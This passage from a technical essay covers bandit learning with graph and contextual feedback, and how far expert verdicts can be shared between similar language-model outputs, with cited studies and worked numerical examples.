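Their algorithm is a variant of UCB, a standard method that adds an allowance for uncertainty to each action's average reward and picks the action with the highest total. In each round, the learner:

1. averages, for each action, all the converted observations from that action and its neighbours
2. adds an allowance of order √(ln(KT)/n) for noise, where n is the number of those observations, and a further ε for bias
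3. uses the action with the highest total

With high probability, every action's total is at least its true average reward. The chosen action has the highest total, so it can be worse than the best action by at most twice its own allowance. Adding up this shortfall over all rounds gives regret of order

$$\sqrt{\alpha T} + \varepsilon T$$

up to logarithmic factors. The noise allowances give the first term. On graph A, the sum of 1/√n over the rounds in which the learner uses one answer is at most 2√(number of those rounds), and for three answers together this is at most 2√(3T). The bias allowance doesn't shrink with more observations, so it contributes about 2ε in every round.

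Ignoring constants, an ε of 0.01 adds 100 to a first term of 173 on graph A over 10,000 rounds. At 30,000 rounds, the total reaches √(KT), the regret from ignoring the edges, and after that using the edges makes the guarantee worse. The εT term arises because the learner keeps averaging in the neighbours' verdicts after it has enough of its own. When every output reveals its own loss, a learner in a long deployment can therefore avoid this term by eventually ceasing to share verdicts between outputs.

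The other option is to reduce ε by measuring the correction more precisely. If experts review both outputs on n questions, the error in the estimated difference is at most about 1/√n, so reducing it to 0.01 can take 10,000 paired reviews. This is worthwhile only for a correction that the system will use many times.

Castiglioni and colleagues face the same choice in their application. A broker offers one price to a seller and another to a buyer, and sees only whether both accept. Their algorithm first makes a rough estimate for every pair of prices and discards the clearly bad ones. It then spends about 1/ε³ rounds estimating how acceptance rates differ between related pairs, and finally runs the UCB variant on the resulting graph. Setting ε near T^(−3/10) gives the best balance, with regret of order T^(7/10), compared with T^(3/4) for the best earlier result. For a million rounds, ε is about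 0.016, and the regret is about 15,800 instead of 31,600, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### Outputs with similar average rewards

In *Graph Feedback Bandits with Similar Arms*, Qi, Guo and Zhu (2024) connect two actions in the graph when their average rewards differ by less than ε. The rewards come from fixed distributions, and choosing an action always reveals its own reward. One of the paper's motivating examples is a music service that infers that a user who likes one song would also like a similar one.

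The mathematics assumes something stronger than the copying that example suggests. When the learner uses an action, it receives a true draw from each neighbour's own reward distribution and adds it to that neighbour's average without correction, so the difference of up to ε between neighbours causes no bias. In the pharmacists' system, the theorems would apply if the experts reviewed every similar reply separately, but not if they reviewed one reply and the system copied that verdict to the others.

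With true draws, similarity helps a great deal. The usual lower bound of order √(αT) requires many nearly equal actions that reveal nothing about one another, but in a similarity graph nearly equal actions always share an edge. An action with no edge to the best one is at least ε worse, so the learner can rule it out quickly. Among any three neighbours of the best action, at least two share an edge, because all three averages lie within ε of the best action's average. In *Graph Feedback Bandits on Similar Arms*, Qi, Guo and colleagues (2025) prove that the regret can be of order √T ln T, with no factor of α. They also prove that no learner can keep it below √T/80 on every problem once T exceeds 1/(4ε²).

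The Double-UCB algorithm gets this rate by applying UCB twice. It first plays unobserved actions until it has observed every action. The actions it played become representatives, and no two of them share an edge. In each later round, it picks the most promising representative, then plays the most promising action in that representative's neighbourhood. The main term of the regret bound is 16√T ln(√2 T), which is larger than T for games shorter than about 29,000 rounds.

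A second, more cautious algorithm, Conservative-UCB, picks the action in the neighbourhood with the highest lower confidence limit. An action that the learner has rarely observed has a low limit, so the learner does not pick it until side observations show that it is good. The regret of Conservative-UCB grows only as ln T, but the bound also contains ε/Δ², where Δ is now the smallest gap between any two actions within 2ε of the best. If two of these actions are almost equally good, the bound is too large to be useful.

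Caution matters more when new actions keep arriving, as answers do on a question-and-answer site. Suppose one new action arrives in each round and the average rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Double-UCB tries too many of the promising new actions, and its regret grows in proportion to T. Conservative-UCB waits for evidence from a new action's neighbours before trying it, which keeps its regret at order √T, up to logarithmic factors. A team that adds prompts or model versions every week has a similar problem, though it would need true reviews of the neighbours to get this guarantee.

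The 2025 paper tested the effect of similarity with 10,000 actions and 100,000 rounds. It ran the same UCB algorithm on pairs of problems with identical graphs, where only one problem in each pair had similar rewards for neighbouring actions. Regret was lower when neighbours were similar, and it fell as ε increased. If verdicts had been copied between neighbours, a larger ε would also have increased the bias. These experiments therefore support reviewing similar outputs together, but they did not test whether one verdict can replace another.

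There is also a way to use similarity without any side observations. Valko describes spectral bandits, in which the learner sees only the reward of the action it used but assumes that rewards change little along the edges of a similarity graph. The measure of smoothness is the sum over all edges of

$$\text{weight} \times (\text{difference in reward})^2$$

The learner fits a function with a small sum to the rewards it has seen. On graph A, a perfectly smooth function has one value per answer, so the learner has to learn three numbers instead of 12. Unlike copying, this method can still learn from the verdicts that two wordings of the same answer differ. The regret depends on an "effective dimension", which is often much smaller than the number of actions. The method suits problems with more actions than rounds, such as recommending films from a large catalogue.

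### Choosing a similarity radius

Often there is no natural boundary between similar and different outputs, so the operator has to choose one. Suppose each output is a point in a d-dimensional unit cube, and the average losses of two outputs differ by no more than the distance between them. The operator draws an edge between any two outputs within distance r of each other and shares verdicts along the edges. The bias is then at most r. The independence number is the largest number of outputs that can all be more than r apart, which grows like r^(−d) as r shrinks if the outputs fill the cube.

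Substituting these values into the bound of Castiglioni and colleagues gives a regret of order

$$\sqrt{r^{-d}\,T} + rT$$

A larger radius reduces the first term and increases the second. The two terms are equal when r = T^(−1/(d+2)), and the regret is then of order T^((d+1)/(d+2)). This is the known rate for bandit problems in which the reward changes gradually over a d-dimensional space.

For T = 1,000,000 and d = 2, the best radius is about 0.03, which gives an independence number of about 1,000 and makes each term of the bound about 31,600. For d = 20, the best radius is 0.53, more than half the side of the cube. Each term is then about 534,000, so the bound exceeds a million and guarantees nothing. A radius of 0.1 is optimal at 10^(d+2) rounds, which is 10,000 rounds for d = 2 and 10^22 for d = 20.

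The relevant dimension d is the number of directions in which the outputs actually vary, which may be much smaller than the number of coordinates used to represent them. If losses can change by up to L times the distance, with L > 1, the best radius shrinks to (L²T)^(−1/(d+2)).

For a finite list of outputs, α cannot exceed K, so the formula may give much too high a value. It is better to compute or bound α for the actual outputs at several radii. The operator also needs to measure how much losses differ within each radius. The table shows an invented example with 1,000 outputs. The last two columns give √(αT) + εT.

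| Radius | Largest difference in average loss, ε | α | 10,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no sharing) | 0 | 1,000 | 3,160 | 31,600 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 400 | 2,100 | 30,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 100 | 1,300 | 40,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 20 | 1,450 | 104,000 |

Over 10,000 rounds, a radius of 0.1 is best and cuts the figure by more than half. Over a million rounds, the best radius is 0.05, which is hardly better than no sharing, and a radius of 0.2 more than triples the figure. An operator who doesn't know how long the system will run could start with a wide radius and narrow it as verdicts accumulate.

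## When every round brings a new prompt

Regret as defined so far compares the learner with one action used in every round, which is a weak standard when prompts differ. Suppose half of the pharmacists' questions are routine and half concern dangerous drug interactions. Answering directly has an average loss of 0.1 on routine questions and 0.7 on interactions, while referring the pharmacist to a doctor has an average loss of 0.5 on routine questions and 0.2 on interactions. The average loss per question is therefore 0.35 for always referring and 0.4 for always answering. A learner with zero regret could still have a total loss of 3,500 over 10,000 questions, compared with 1,500 for a rule that refers only the questions about interactions.

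Choosing between models has the same problem. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) gives win rates for six older language models on a public dataset of prompts. The best model wins on only 32 percent of the prompts.

One solution, described earlier, is to treat each policy as an action. But with 12 replies and 20 kinds of question there are more than 10^21 policies, and algorithms like Exp3-IX keep a weight for each. Contextual bandits avoid listing every policy by predicting losses from the prompt.

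### Regret against the best policy

In the contextual version, each round starts with a context x, which is whatever the learner knows about the prompt. It is often an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text. The learner picks an action I, and the graph reveals the losses of I's out-neighbours for this prompt. Regret is now

$$R_T = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \ell_t(I_t) - \sum_t \ell_t\big(\pi^*(x_t)\big)\Big]$$

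where the policy π\* picks the action with the lowest expected loss for each context.

When every prompt is new, past verdicts are useful only if something links them to the current prompt. The usual link is realisability, the assumption that the learner's class of loss predictors contains one, f\*, that gives the correct expected loss of every action for every prompt. An adversary may still choose the prompts and the graphs.

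### Predicting losses, then choosing

Zhang, Vrousgou and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Contextual Bandits with Feedback Graphs*, give an algorithm called SquareCB.G for the informed setting. In each round, the learner:

1. sees the context and the graph
2. uses a regression model to predict the loss of every action
3. chooses probabilities p by solving the problem below, and draws an action
4. adds all the revealed losses to the regression data

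The problem in step 3 is

$$\min_p\ \max_{k,\,f}\ \ \sum_i p(i)f(i) - f(k) - \frac{\gamma}{4}\sum_i P(i)\big(\hat f(i)-f(i)\big)^2$$

Here f̂(i) is the predicted loss of action i, f(i) is a possible true value of that loss, k is the action that might be best, and P(i) is again the probability of observing i's loss. The first two terms are the regret in this round if f is correct. Subtracting the last term allows the learner some regret when its predictions are badly wrong and its choice is likely to reveal the error, because observing the error improves the regression.

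Let D be the value of this problem. Whatever the true losses are, the round's expected regret is at most D plus γ/4 times the expected squared error on the revealed losses. Over the whole game, these errors add up to at most Reg, the regression's regret, which is how far its total squared error can exceed that of the best predictor in the class. So R is at most ΣD + γReg/4.

The graph affects only D. By the minimax theorem, D stays the same if the adversary first announces the probability that each action is the best one. The learner can then use these probabilities as p. The predicted losses cancel on average, and the remainder is at most (1/γ) Σ p(i)/P(i). The sum is the Q from the analysis of Exp3-SET, which is at most α if every action has a self-loop and all edges run both ways. For other strongly observable graphs, the bound on D has an extra logarithm. Setting γ = √(αT/Reg) gives regret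 of order √(αT × Reg), up to logarithms.

For a class of a million predictors, Reg is of order ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8. Ignoring constants, the regret over 10,000 rounds is then about 640 on graph A and 1,290 under bandit feedback. Both figures are larger than the earlier ones, which measured regret against the best fixed action, but the comparator here is much stronger and saves 2,000 in the pharmacists' example.

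In apple tasting, a simple formula solves step 3 up to a constant factor. If withholding has the lower predicted loss, the learner withholds. Otherwise it withholds with probability 2/(4 + γ × difference in predicted loss). With the same class and 10,000 rounds, γ is about 27. The learner then withholds 11 percent of replies for which releasing looks better by 0.5, and 37 percent of those for which it looks better by only 0.05, so reviews go mainly to doubtful cases. With a million rounds, the 11 percent falls to 1.4 percent.

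When the graph changes from prompt to prompt, the average α replaces α in the bound, and the learner doesn't have to compute this average. For weakly observable graphs, the bound's main term is δ^(1/3)T^(2/3)Reg^(1/3).

In experiments on a collection of news articles, SquareCB.G did best with full information and worst with bandit feedback. When only the chosen action's loss was hidden, its performance was much closer to the full-information result. To isolate the effect of the choice rule, a second experiment gave the same revealed losses to SquareCB, an older algorithm that ignores the graph when choosing an action. SquareCB.G did consistently better, and its results varied less, particularly in the early rounds. In a simulated inventory problem where α is always 1, SquareCB.G did about equally well with 101, 301 and 501 actions, while SquareCB got worse as the number of actions grew.

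SquareCB.G needs a regression method whose guarantee holds for data in any order. *Stochastic Graph Bandit Learning with Side-Observations* (Gong and Zhang, 2023) instead uses ordinary least squares, refitting each time the number of rounds doubles. This requires the contexts and graphs to be drawn independently from fixed distributions. The algorithm limits its exploration to actions that at least one still-plausible predictor ranks best, which lowers regret when the best action is clearly better than the rest.

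### When the learner has to predict the graph too

In the uninformed setting, the learner can't solve the problem in step 3 because it doesn't know P(i). *Efficient Contextual Bandits with Uninformed Feedback Graphs* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds a second regression that predicts, for each context, the probability that choosing i reveals the loss of j. Its algorithm, SquareCB.UG, uses these predictions in place of the true graph and requires realisability for the graph as well as for the losses.

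The second regression has to minimise log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. Suppose the model predicts a 5 percent chance of an edge that never appears. The squared error is only 0.0025, but the learner keeps expecting information it won't get. The proof measures this harm by (difference)²/(sum of the two probabilities), which is 0.05 here, and low log loss keeps its total small.

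If the learner sees the whole graph after choosing, its regret is of order √(αT × Reg), up to logarithms, where α takes its average value and Reg is the larger of the two regressions' regrets. If it sees only which losses its own choice revealed, α is instead the largest value for any graph in the class. These bounds are far better than the √(KT) that Cohen and colleagues proved unavoidable for some hidden graphs. They can hold only if, for a given prompt, the chance of seeing a verdict doesn't depend on the verdict itself.

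The experiments simulated a bidder in auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays what they bid. In 5,000 rounds of synthetic data, SquareCB.UG's regret hardly changed when the number of possible bids rose from 26 to 76, while SquareCB's increased. A greedy learner, which always makes the bid with the lowest predicted loss, did quite well when the contexts were diverse, but about as badly as never bidding when they weren't. On eBay data, the greedy learner's results were unstable, and SquareCB.UG again did best. A system that always sends the reply it predicts to be best, and learns only from reviews of those replies, is greedy in the same way.

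### If no predictor in the class is right

For expert review, realisability means that some predictor in the class correctly gives the average verdict on each type of reply from the context alone. It fails if the context leaves out something that affects the verdict, such as the patient's age. It also fails if reviewers become stricter halfway through, since f\* can't change over time.

Collecting more reviews doesn't fix this kind of failure. If the predictors in the opening example can't distinguish routine questions from those about interactions, the best the learner can do is refer every question. Its regret is then 0.2 per question, or 2,000 over 10,000 questions.

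A larger class makes realisability more plausible but raises Reg. Squaring the number of predictors in a finite class only doubles ln(size) and raises the regret by 41 percent. A linear predictor with d weights has a higher Reg, of order d ln(T/d). On graph A over 10,000 rounds, the regret is about 1,900 for d = 20 and 7,700 for d = 768, a common embedding size. The second figure far exceeds the 2,000 that the best policy saves, so it makes sense to compress embeddings before using them.

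Wei and colleagues assume linear realisability and a budget of m reviews. Their regret bound is of order dT/√m, up to logarithms, if each review reveals the losses of all K models, and dT√(K/m) if it reveals only the loss of the model used. Ignoring constants, with d = 20, the first bound guarantees an excess loss of 0.1 per prompt after about 40,000 reviews. Their lower bound has √d in place of d, so as few as 2,000 might be enough.

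Their algorithm requests reviews at regular intervals. Each time, it can choose any past prompt, and it picks the one that adds the most to what earlier reviews covered. Reviewing only the prompt that arrives at each interval can fail completely. For example, if reviews always happen in the morning and the evening questions have nothing in common with the morning ones, the learner never finds out how to answer the evening questions.

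The regression also assumes that edges reveal true losses. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this assumption. Its learner sends each prompt to one model, observes how well that model did, and uses a small neural network to predict how related models would have done. If each prediction's error is a fixed bias per model plus noise of at most ε, the extra regret is of order ε√(αKT), or 600ε on graph A over 10,000 rounds.

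One way to use the predictions is to pool them with the true scores. On two routing benchmarks, SPROUT and RouterBench, this did worse than a standard bandit algorithm that ignores the predictions. Another way is to run one learner with the predictions and one without, and shift weight towards whichever does better. On three benchmarks, this second method's average score, which balances accuracy against cost, was 7.0, 2.3 and 0.8 percent higher than that of the best competing online method.

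Sridhar and colleagues also checked their assumption by fitting a second model to the prediction errors. Using the prompt's embedding reduced the unexplained error by 5 to 13 percent compared with a fixed bias per model, so the bias varies with the prompt. An operator can run the same check on any loss predictor. It shows when the class of predictors is too simple, but can't detect the effect of information missing from the embedding.

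### Reviews that count for every kind of prompt

*Stochastic contextual bandits with graph feedback* (Wen, Han and Zhou, 2024) sorts contexts into M kinds instead of using a class of predictors. Each kind has its own fixed average loss for every action, and the paper assumes that a choice reveals its out-neighbours' losses for all M kinds at once. This is called cross-learning, and *Contextual Bandits with Cross-learning* (2018) introduced it. It occurs in auctions, where a bidder who knows which bids would have won can calculate the profit from each bid for any value of the item.

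A pass or fail on one patient's question doesn't give this much information. The pharmacists would have to record facts about standard replies, such as which warnings each contains, and use a formula to turn these facts into a loss for every kind of patient.

With cross-learning, α may no longer determine the regret. The number that replaces it can be as large as the maximum acyclic subgraph (MAS) number, which is the size of the largest set of actions whose edges among them, apart from self-loops, contain no directed cycle. Exp3-SET's guarantee for one-way edges also depends on the MAS number. In the earlier line of 12 outputs, where each output reveals itself and all those after it, α is 1 but the MAS number is 12, because the line has no such cycle. The two numbers are equal if all edges run both ways, as on graph A.

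The difference matters because of the order in which prompts arrive. Suppose the actions are the outputs in this line, and six kinds of question arrive in six separate blocks. Only outputs 11 and 12 are good in the first block, only 9 and 10 in the second, and so on. Within a block, the learner can compare the two candidates by using the first, with a regret of about √(T/6), or 41 when T is 10,000 rounds. But reviews of outputs 11 and 12 reveal nothing about 9 and 10, so the learner has to start again in every block, and its total regret is about 245. If the blocks arrive in the reverse order, the first block's reviews already cover nearly all the later outputs, and the total regret is of order √T, or 100.

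Wen and colleagues define β_M as the largest total size of M independent sets in which no action in an earlier set reveals one in a later set. It equals α when M is 1 and reaches the MAS number once M is at least that large. They prove that regret is at least of order √(β_M T) in long enough games. In the example, β_6 is 6, so √(β_6 T) is √(6 × 10,000), or about 245. An algorithm can match the lower bound, up to logarithmic factors, if no kind of question returns after another has replaced it. If kinds can return, Wen and colleagues match the bound only for some graphs, including those with two-way edges and lines like the one in the example.

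Earlier work left open whether α is enough when contexts arrive at random. Huang and Huang (2025) proved that it is in *Nearly Tight Bounds for Cross-Learning Contextual Bandits with Graphical Feedback*. If each context comes independently from the same distribution, regret is of order √(αT) for any fixed strongly observable graph, with only logarithmic dependence on M. The result holds even if an adversary sets the losses in advance, and the learner doesn't need to know the distribution. *Optimal cross-learning for contextual bandits with unknown context distributions* (2024) had obtained √(KT) without a graph. *Contextual Bandits with Cross-learning* shows that random arrival is essential when losses are adversarial, because cross-learning may not help at all if the adversary also chooses the contexts.

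Huang and Huang tested their algorithm with nine actions, 1,000 contexts and α = 4. After 10,000 rounds its regret was 476, compared with 733 for an algorithm that used cross-learning but ignored the graph, 2,404 for one that used the graph but learned separately for each context, and 2,583 for one that used neither the graph nor cross-learning.

An operator who works through a backlog sorted by topic creates the kind of prompt sequence that makes the problem hard. Shuffling the backlog first makes the prompts arrive in nearly random order, which helps if reviews carry over between topics and some edges in the graph run only one way.

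When the graph is weakly observable, as with paid reviews, whether reviews carry over between kinds of question matters more than the order in which questions arrive. With full cross-learning, where a review counts for every kind, Wen and colleagues obtain regret of order δ^(1/3)T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, however many kinds there are. If a review counts only for its own kind, δ becomes δM, where M is the number of kinds, so eight kinds double the regret.

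## Testing whether similar outputs deserve the same verdict

Sharing a verdict between two outputs works only if an expert who reviewed both would judge them alike. The theorems so far assume that this holds, or that it fails by a known amount ε, but with real outputs the operator has to test whether it holds and, if not, by how much it fails.

### Inferring verdicts from a similarity graph

In the simplest case, the operator has a batch of N outputs, reviews m of them, and infers the other N − m verdicts from a graph that joins similar outputs. Each verdict is a pass or a fail. An edge is mixed if its two outputs have different true verdicts, and Φ is the number of mixed edges. A natural rule, called mincut, chooses verdicts for the unreviewed outputs so that as few edges as possible join a pass to a fail.

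The number of mistakes depends on Φ and on which outputs the experts review. Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues (2018), in *Active Learning on Trees and Graphs*, measure the effect of that choice by

$$\Psi = \max_{S}\ \frac{\text{number of outputs in } S}{\text{number of edges leaving } S}$$

where S can be any set of unreviewed outputs. An adversary who reverses every verdict in S causes as many mistakes as S has members, and only the edges leaving S become mixed. So Ψ is the number of mistakes that each mixed edge can buy, and mincut makes at most 2ΨΦ mistakes.

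Suppose 1,001 drafts form a line, each a small edit of the one before. The experts review the first draft and every tenth one after it, 101 in total. Each stretch between two reviewed drafts has nine drafts and two edges leading out, so Ψ is 4.5. If drafts 1 to 20 are good and the rest are bad, the only mixed edge is between drafts 20 and 21. The experts pass draft 11 and fail draft 21, and the operator gives each draft in between the verdict of the nearer one. Drafts 17 to 20 wrongly fail, and draft 16 may too, because it is equally far from both. With ten mixed edges, at most 50 of the 900 inferred verdicts are wrong.

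Halving the number of drafts reviewed roughly doubles the number of mistakes. For N drafts on a line with Φ mixed edges, m reviews give a combined total of reviews and mistakes of order m + NΦ/m, which is smallest when m = √(NΦ). With 1,000 drafts and ten mixed edges, that is 100 reviews. If one mistake counts as much as four reviews, the best number doubles to 200.

Which outputs the operator reviews can matter more than how many. Suppose 600 replies are edits of a good template and are all good, while 400 are edits of a bad template and are all bad. Each reply has an edge to its template, and one edge joins the two templates. Reviewing the two templates gives the correct verdict on every reply. If the operator reviews two outputs at random instead, both come from the larger group 36 percent of the time, and the operator then passes all 400 bad replies.

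In dense graphs, the count of mixed edges exaggerates the difficulty. If every pair among 50 outputs shares an edge and one output is bad, 49 edges are mixed. Suppose the experts review one output at random and the operator copies the verdict to the others. Usually they pick a good output, which leads to one mistake. With probability 1/50 they pick the bad one, which leads to 49 mistakes, so the average is 1.96 mistakes.

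Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' lower bound for general graphs corrects for density by weighting each mixed edge by its effective resistance, which is the electrical resistance between its two ends if every edge were a one-ohm resistor. In a tree, each edge's effective resistance is 1. In a group of 50 outputs that all share edges, it is 2/50, because the current has many other routes. If one output in the group is bad and the other 49 are good, there are 49 mixed edges, and the weighted count is 49 × 2/50 = 1.96. For any mixture of good and bad outputs in such a group, the weighted count equals the average number of mistakes from copying a random output's verdict to the rest. On any graph, and for any K up to N/2, a learner that reviews up to a quarter of the outputs can still make K/4 mistakes on average when the weighted count is at most K.

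Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues gave an efficient way to choose nearly optimal reviews on trees, but left the problem open for general graphs. *An Approximation Algorithm for Graph Label Selection* (2026) addresses general graphs with a method similar to diversity sampling, which spreads the reviews over different parts of the graph.

The operator can also use earlier verdicts to choose which output to review next. The algorithm S² (Dasarathy, Nowak and Zhu, 2015) reviews random outputs until it has a pass and a fail. It then repeatedly finds the shortest path between any passed output and any failed one, and reviews the output in the middle of that path. When it finds a mixed edge, it deletes the edge and continues with the next shortest path. If the line of drafts has one mixed edge, and S² already has a pass at one end of the line and a fail at the other, it needs about ten more reviews to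 locate the edge exactly.

In the worst case, S² hardly helps, because an adversary can give every reviewed output the same verdict and hide the failures between them, so the bisecting never starts. Dasarathy and colleagues reply that real verdicts are not adversarial. Even so, S² relies on random reviews to find each isolated group of bad outputs. In a large collection, it takes about 300 random reviews to have a 95 percent chance of finding a group that makes up 1 percent of the outputs.

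S² needs many more reviews when reviewers make mistakes, because its noise-tolerant version repeats each review and takes the majority verdict. With 1,000 outputs, reviewers who err 10 percent of the time, and a 5 percent error allowance in the theorem, it needs 31 verdicts per output. The calculation assumes that reviewers err independently, which is doubtful if they share a misconception.

### What experiments with model outputs have found

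Direct evidence is thin. There seems to be no study that measures how often experts agree on neighbouring outputs from a current frontier model.

The closest study is *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* by Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026). They asked ten models of up to 32 billion parameters for precise facts about 100 recurring events in 2020 and 2022, and sampled 150 responses from each model to each of the 200 prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked the responses as correct or incorrect. The researchers then removed responses with uncertain labels and prompts with too few correct or too few incorrect responses, which left about 231,000 of the 300,000 responses.

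Closeness alone was a poor guide to correctness, because a correct and an incorrect response to the same prompt were on average only 1.13 times as far apart as two correct or two incorrect responses. Ricco and colleagues therefore used some of the labels to find the direction in the embedding space that best separates correct from incorrect responses. They classified the other responses by their position along this direction and were right 87.2 percent of the time, with averages for individual models ranging from 82.7 to 92.5 percent. Accuracy levelled off after 30 to 60 labels.

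For a question that users ask again and again, this suggests that about 50 reviews could replace 150, at the price of roughly one wrong verdict in eight among the inferred ones. There are several reasons to expect less in practice:

- The accuracy and F1 score together suggest that the more common label covered about two-thirds of the responses, so guessing it every time would already have been right that often.
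- Claude's labels matched human ones in 87.9 percent of a sample of 1,000. If its errors are independent of the classifier's, the inferred verdicts would match human ones only about 78 percent of the time.
- Each direction applies to one prompt and one model, and the study didn't test whether it carries over to others. The pharmacists, who get a new question in every round, couldn't use it.

Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer (2026), in *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions*, ran this test on a different kind of text. They took 992 students' human-graded solutions to four thermodynamics problems and checked whether solutions with similar embeddings had similar scores. They tried nine embedding methods and five ways of transcribing the handwriting. The best rank correlation between similarity and closeness in score was 0.198, where 1 would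 be perfect agreement. Even the most similar pairs differed in score nearly as much as random pairs.

Clustering did no better. In the best arrangement, 73 percent of the solutions fell into clusters of at least five, and the scores within a cluster spanned about seven points. This result is optimistic because Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer used the scores to choose the number of clusters. They recommend using such clusters to organise human review but advise against using them to assign grades.

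Embeddings can sometimes separate correct answers from wrong ones. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) compared 10,000 grounded and hallucinated answers from the benchmark HaluEval. Plain embedding similarity ranked a random grounded answer above a random hallucinated one 94 percent of the time. How well this works depends heavily on where the wrong answers come from. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) points out that hallucinations made by swapping answers between questions are trivial to detect because they are about something else. Real hallucinations keep the topic and style of a faithful answer, so an operator should test similarity on mistakes the model has made.

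Grouping outputs by meaning works better than grouping them by embedding. The usual tool is an entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another. Two answers share a cluster if each entails the other. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) audited such clusters for 100 factual questions with ten responses each, using a language model whose judgements were checked by people. About 6 percent of the clusters were wrong, mostly because the method had put responses with the same meaning, such as two long-winded refusals, in different clusters.

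The results are less clear-cut for longer and more varied claims. In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), a language model rated the cohesion of the paper's clusters at 4.17 out of 5, compared with 3.48 for clusters based on embedding similarity alone. Nearly 14 percent of the checks found a claim that belonged in a cluster but was missing from it. The model's ratings correlated only moderately with human ratings, at 0.68.

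These audits check whether outputs have the same meaning, not whether they deserve the same verdict. If two answers to a factual question state the same fact, they are both right or both wrong, so a cluster with one meaning can share a verdict. But two replies advising a patient can make the same recommendation while only one includes the necessary warning. *Propaganda AI* (2025) found no systematic clustering errors in a manual check, but it still uses its clusters only for triage and not to certify that an answer is correct.

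An expert's judgement can also spread through a written rule. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had six language models label 6,595 utterances from tutoring sessions, following an early version of an expert codebook. They picked out the utterances on which the models disagreed most, measured by the entropy of the six votes. The entropy was scaled so that full agreement scores 0, an even split between two labels scores 0.39, and six different labels score 1. Experts labelled some of these utterances and explained their reasons, and a language model rewrote the codebook accordingly.

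When models labelled new utterances with the rewritten codebook, they matched the experts' consensus 64.9 percent of the time, compared with 57.8 percent for a codebook that experts had spent six months revising. A few hours of well-chosen reviews improved the labels of thousands of utterances. But the models still got more than a third of the labels wrong, and a mistaken rule would affect as many labels as a good one.

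### How similarity misleads

The most dangerous pairs are nearly identical texts with opposite verdicts. "Take with food" and "do not take with food" share most of their words, and one faulty line can break a thousand-line program. To build such cases, Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer wrote five correct statements about the work done by a heat engine and three flawed variants of each, with errors such as an inverted temperature ratio or degrees Celsius in place of absolute temperature. In the embeddings, each correct statement was closer to its own flawed variants than to the other correct statements.

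*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) measures the problem on sets of 1,000 pairs of answers. A score near 1 means the method treats the two answers as equivalent.

| Pair of answers | Should share a verdict? | Method | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct answer and a copy with the key fact changed | no | sentence embedding | 0.91 |
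| Contradictory answers with the same ending | no | a language model's internal states | 0.87 |
| Two correct answers of very different lengths | yes | entailment model | 0.29 |
| A correct sentence and the bare answer | yes | entailment model | 0.27 |

Embeddings tend to create false edges, which let bad outputs pass, while entailment models tend to miss true edges, which leads to unnecessary reviews.

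Hoche and colleagues reduced both errors by training an encoder. They sampled many answers to each question from one model and had another model mark them as right or wrong. The encoder, which also reads the question, learned to place two right answers close together and a wrong answer further away. They then tested whether disagreement among a model's answers predicts that its main answer is wrong. The average chance of ranking a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one was 0.76 with the new encoder, compared with 0.68 for the strongest existing method. This is indirect evidence for sharing verdicts, but it suggests that an operator who has past reviews should train the similarity measure on them.

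Contradictory claims on the same topic can still score as similar, even when their wording differs. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested whether language models recognise particular people, using about 128,000 responses. Responses that showed real recognition averaged 0.88 in similarity to the reference text, and those that didn't averaged 0.80. The two groups' scores overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. An invented biography of a computer scientist still resembles a true one, because it describes the right field.

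Asking a model whether the difference between two texts matters is only a partial remedy. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) introduced 42 kinds of fault into six real grant proposals, leaving each faulty version nearly the same as the original. The model reviewers readily detected when a proposal no longer fitted the funding call, but they largely missed faults in clarity.

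Training the model on shared verdicts creates a further danger. A bad reply that resembles an approved one earns the same reward, so training does nothing to discourage it. If bad replies also have some other advantage, they become more common. Suppose 1 percent of the replies in a group are bad, and they are slightly shorter than the rest, which training rewards. If each update multiplies the odds of a bad reply by 1.5, 37 percent of the group is bad after ten updates. The whole group still passes, because every reply shares the verdict on the good one that the experts approved at the start.

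No direct study of this drift seems to exist. *The Semantic Illusion* offers the nearest evidence. Its older dataset contains errors from GPT-3, many of them invented facts that stand out from the source text. Errors in the style of later models are close to faithful answers and harder to detect by similarity. The paper attributes the change to training on human feedback, but the datasets also differ in task and in how their makers collected the errors, so the cause is uncertain.

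### Testing the edges

An operator can measure all of this on its own outputs, at a modest cost in reviews:

1. Draw random pairs of neighbouring outputs and have experts review both.
2. Review a random sample of the outputs whose verdicts the system inferred.
3. Cut the kinds of edge that fail the test.
4. Repeat the test after every update to the model.

The pairs should reflect how the system uses its edges, so the operator can pick an unreviewed output at random and pair it with the reviewed output whose verdict it would inherit. Picking edges at random gives large groups too much weight. A group of 50 has 1,225 pairs and a group of five has ten, but the system infers only 49 verdicts in the large group and four in the small one.

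If 300 pairs produce no disagreement, the operator can be 95 percent confident that the true disagreement rate is below about 1 percent, because a 1 percent rate would produce at least one disagreement in 95 percent of such tests. A single disagreement raises the limit to 1.6 percent, and five raise it to 3.5 percent.

For losses of 0 or 1, the disagreement rate is also an upper limit on the difference in average loss, which is the ε in the εT penalty for copying verdicts. A test of 300 pairs with no disagreements therefore supports copying on graph A over 10,000 rounds, where ε had to stay below about 0.019, but not over a million rounds. Recording which output of each pair failed also helps. If each side fails equally often, the average losses are the same and the disagreements are closer to noise than to bias.

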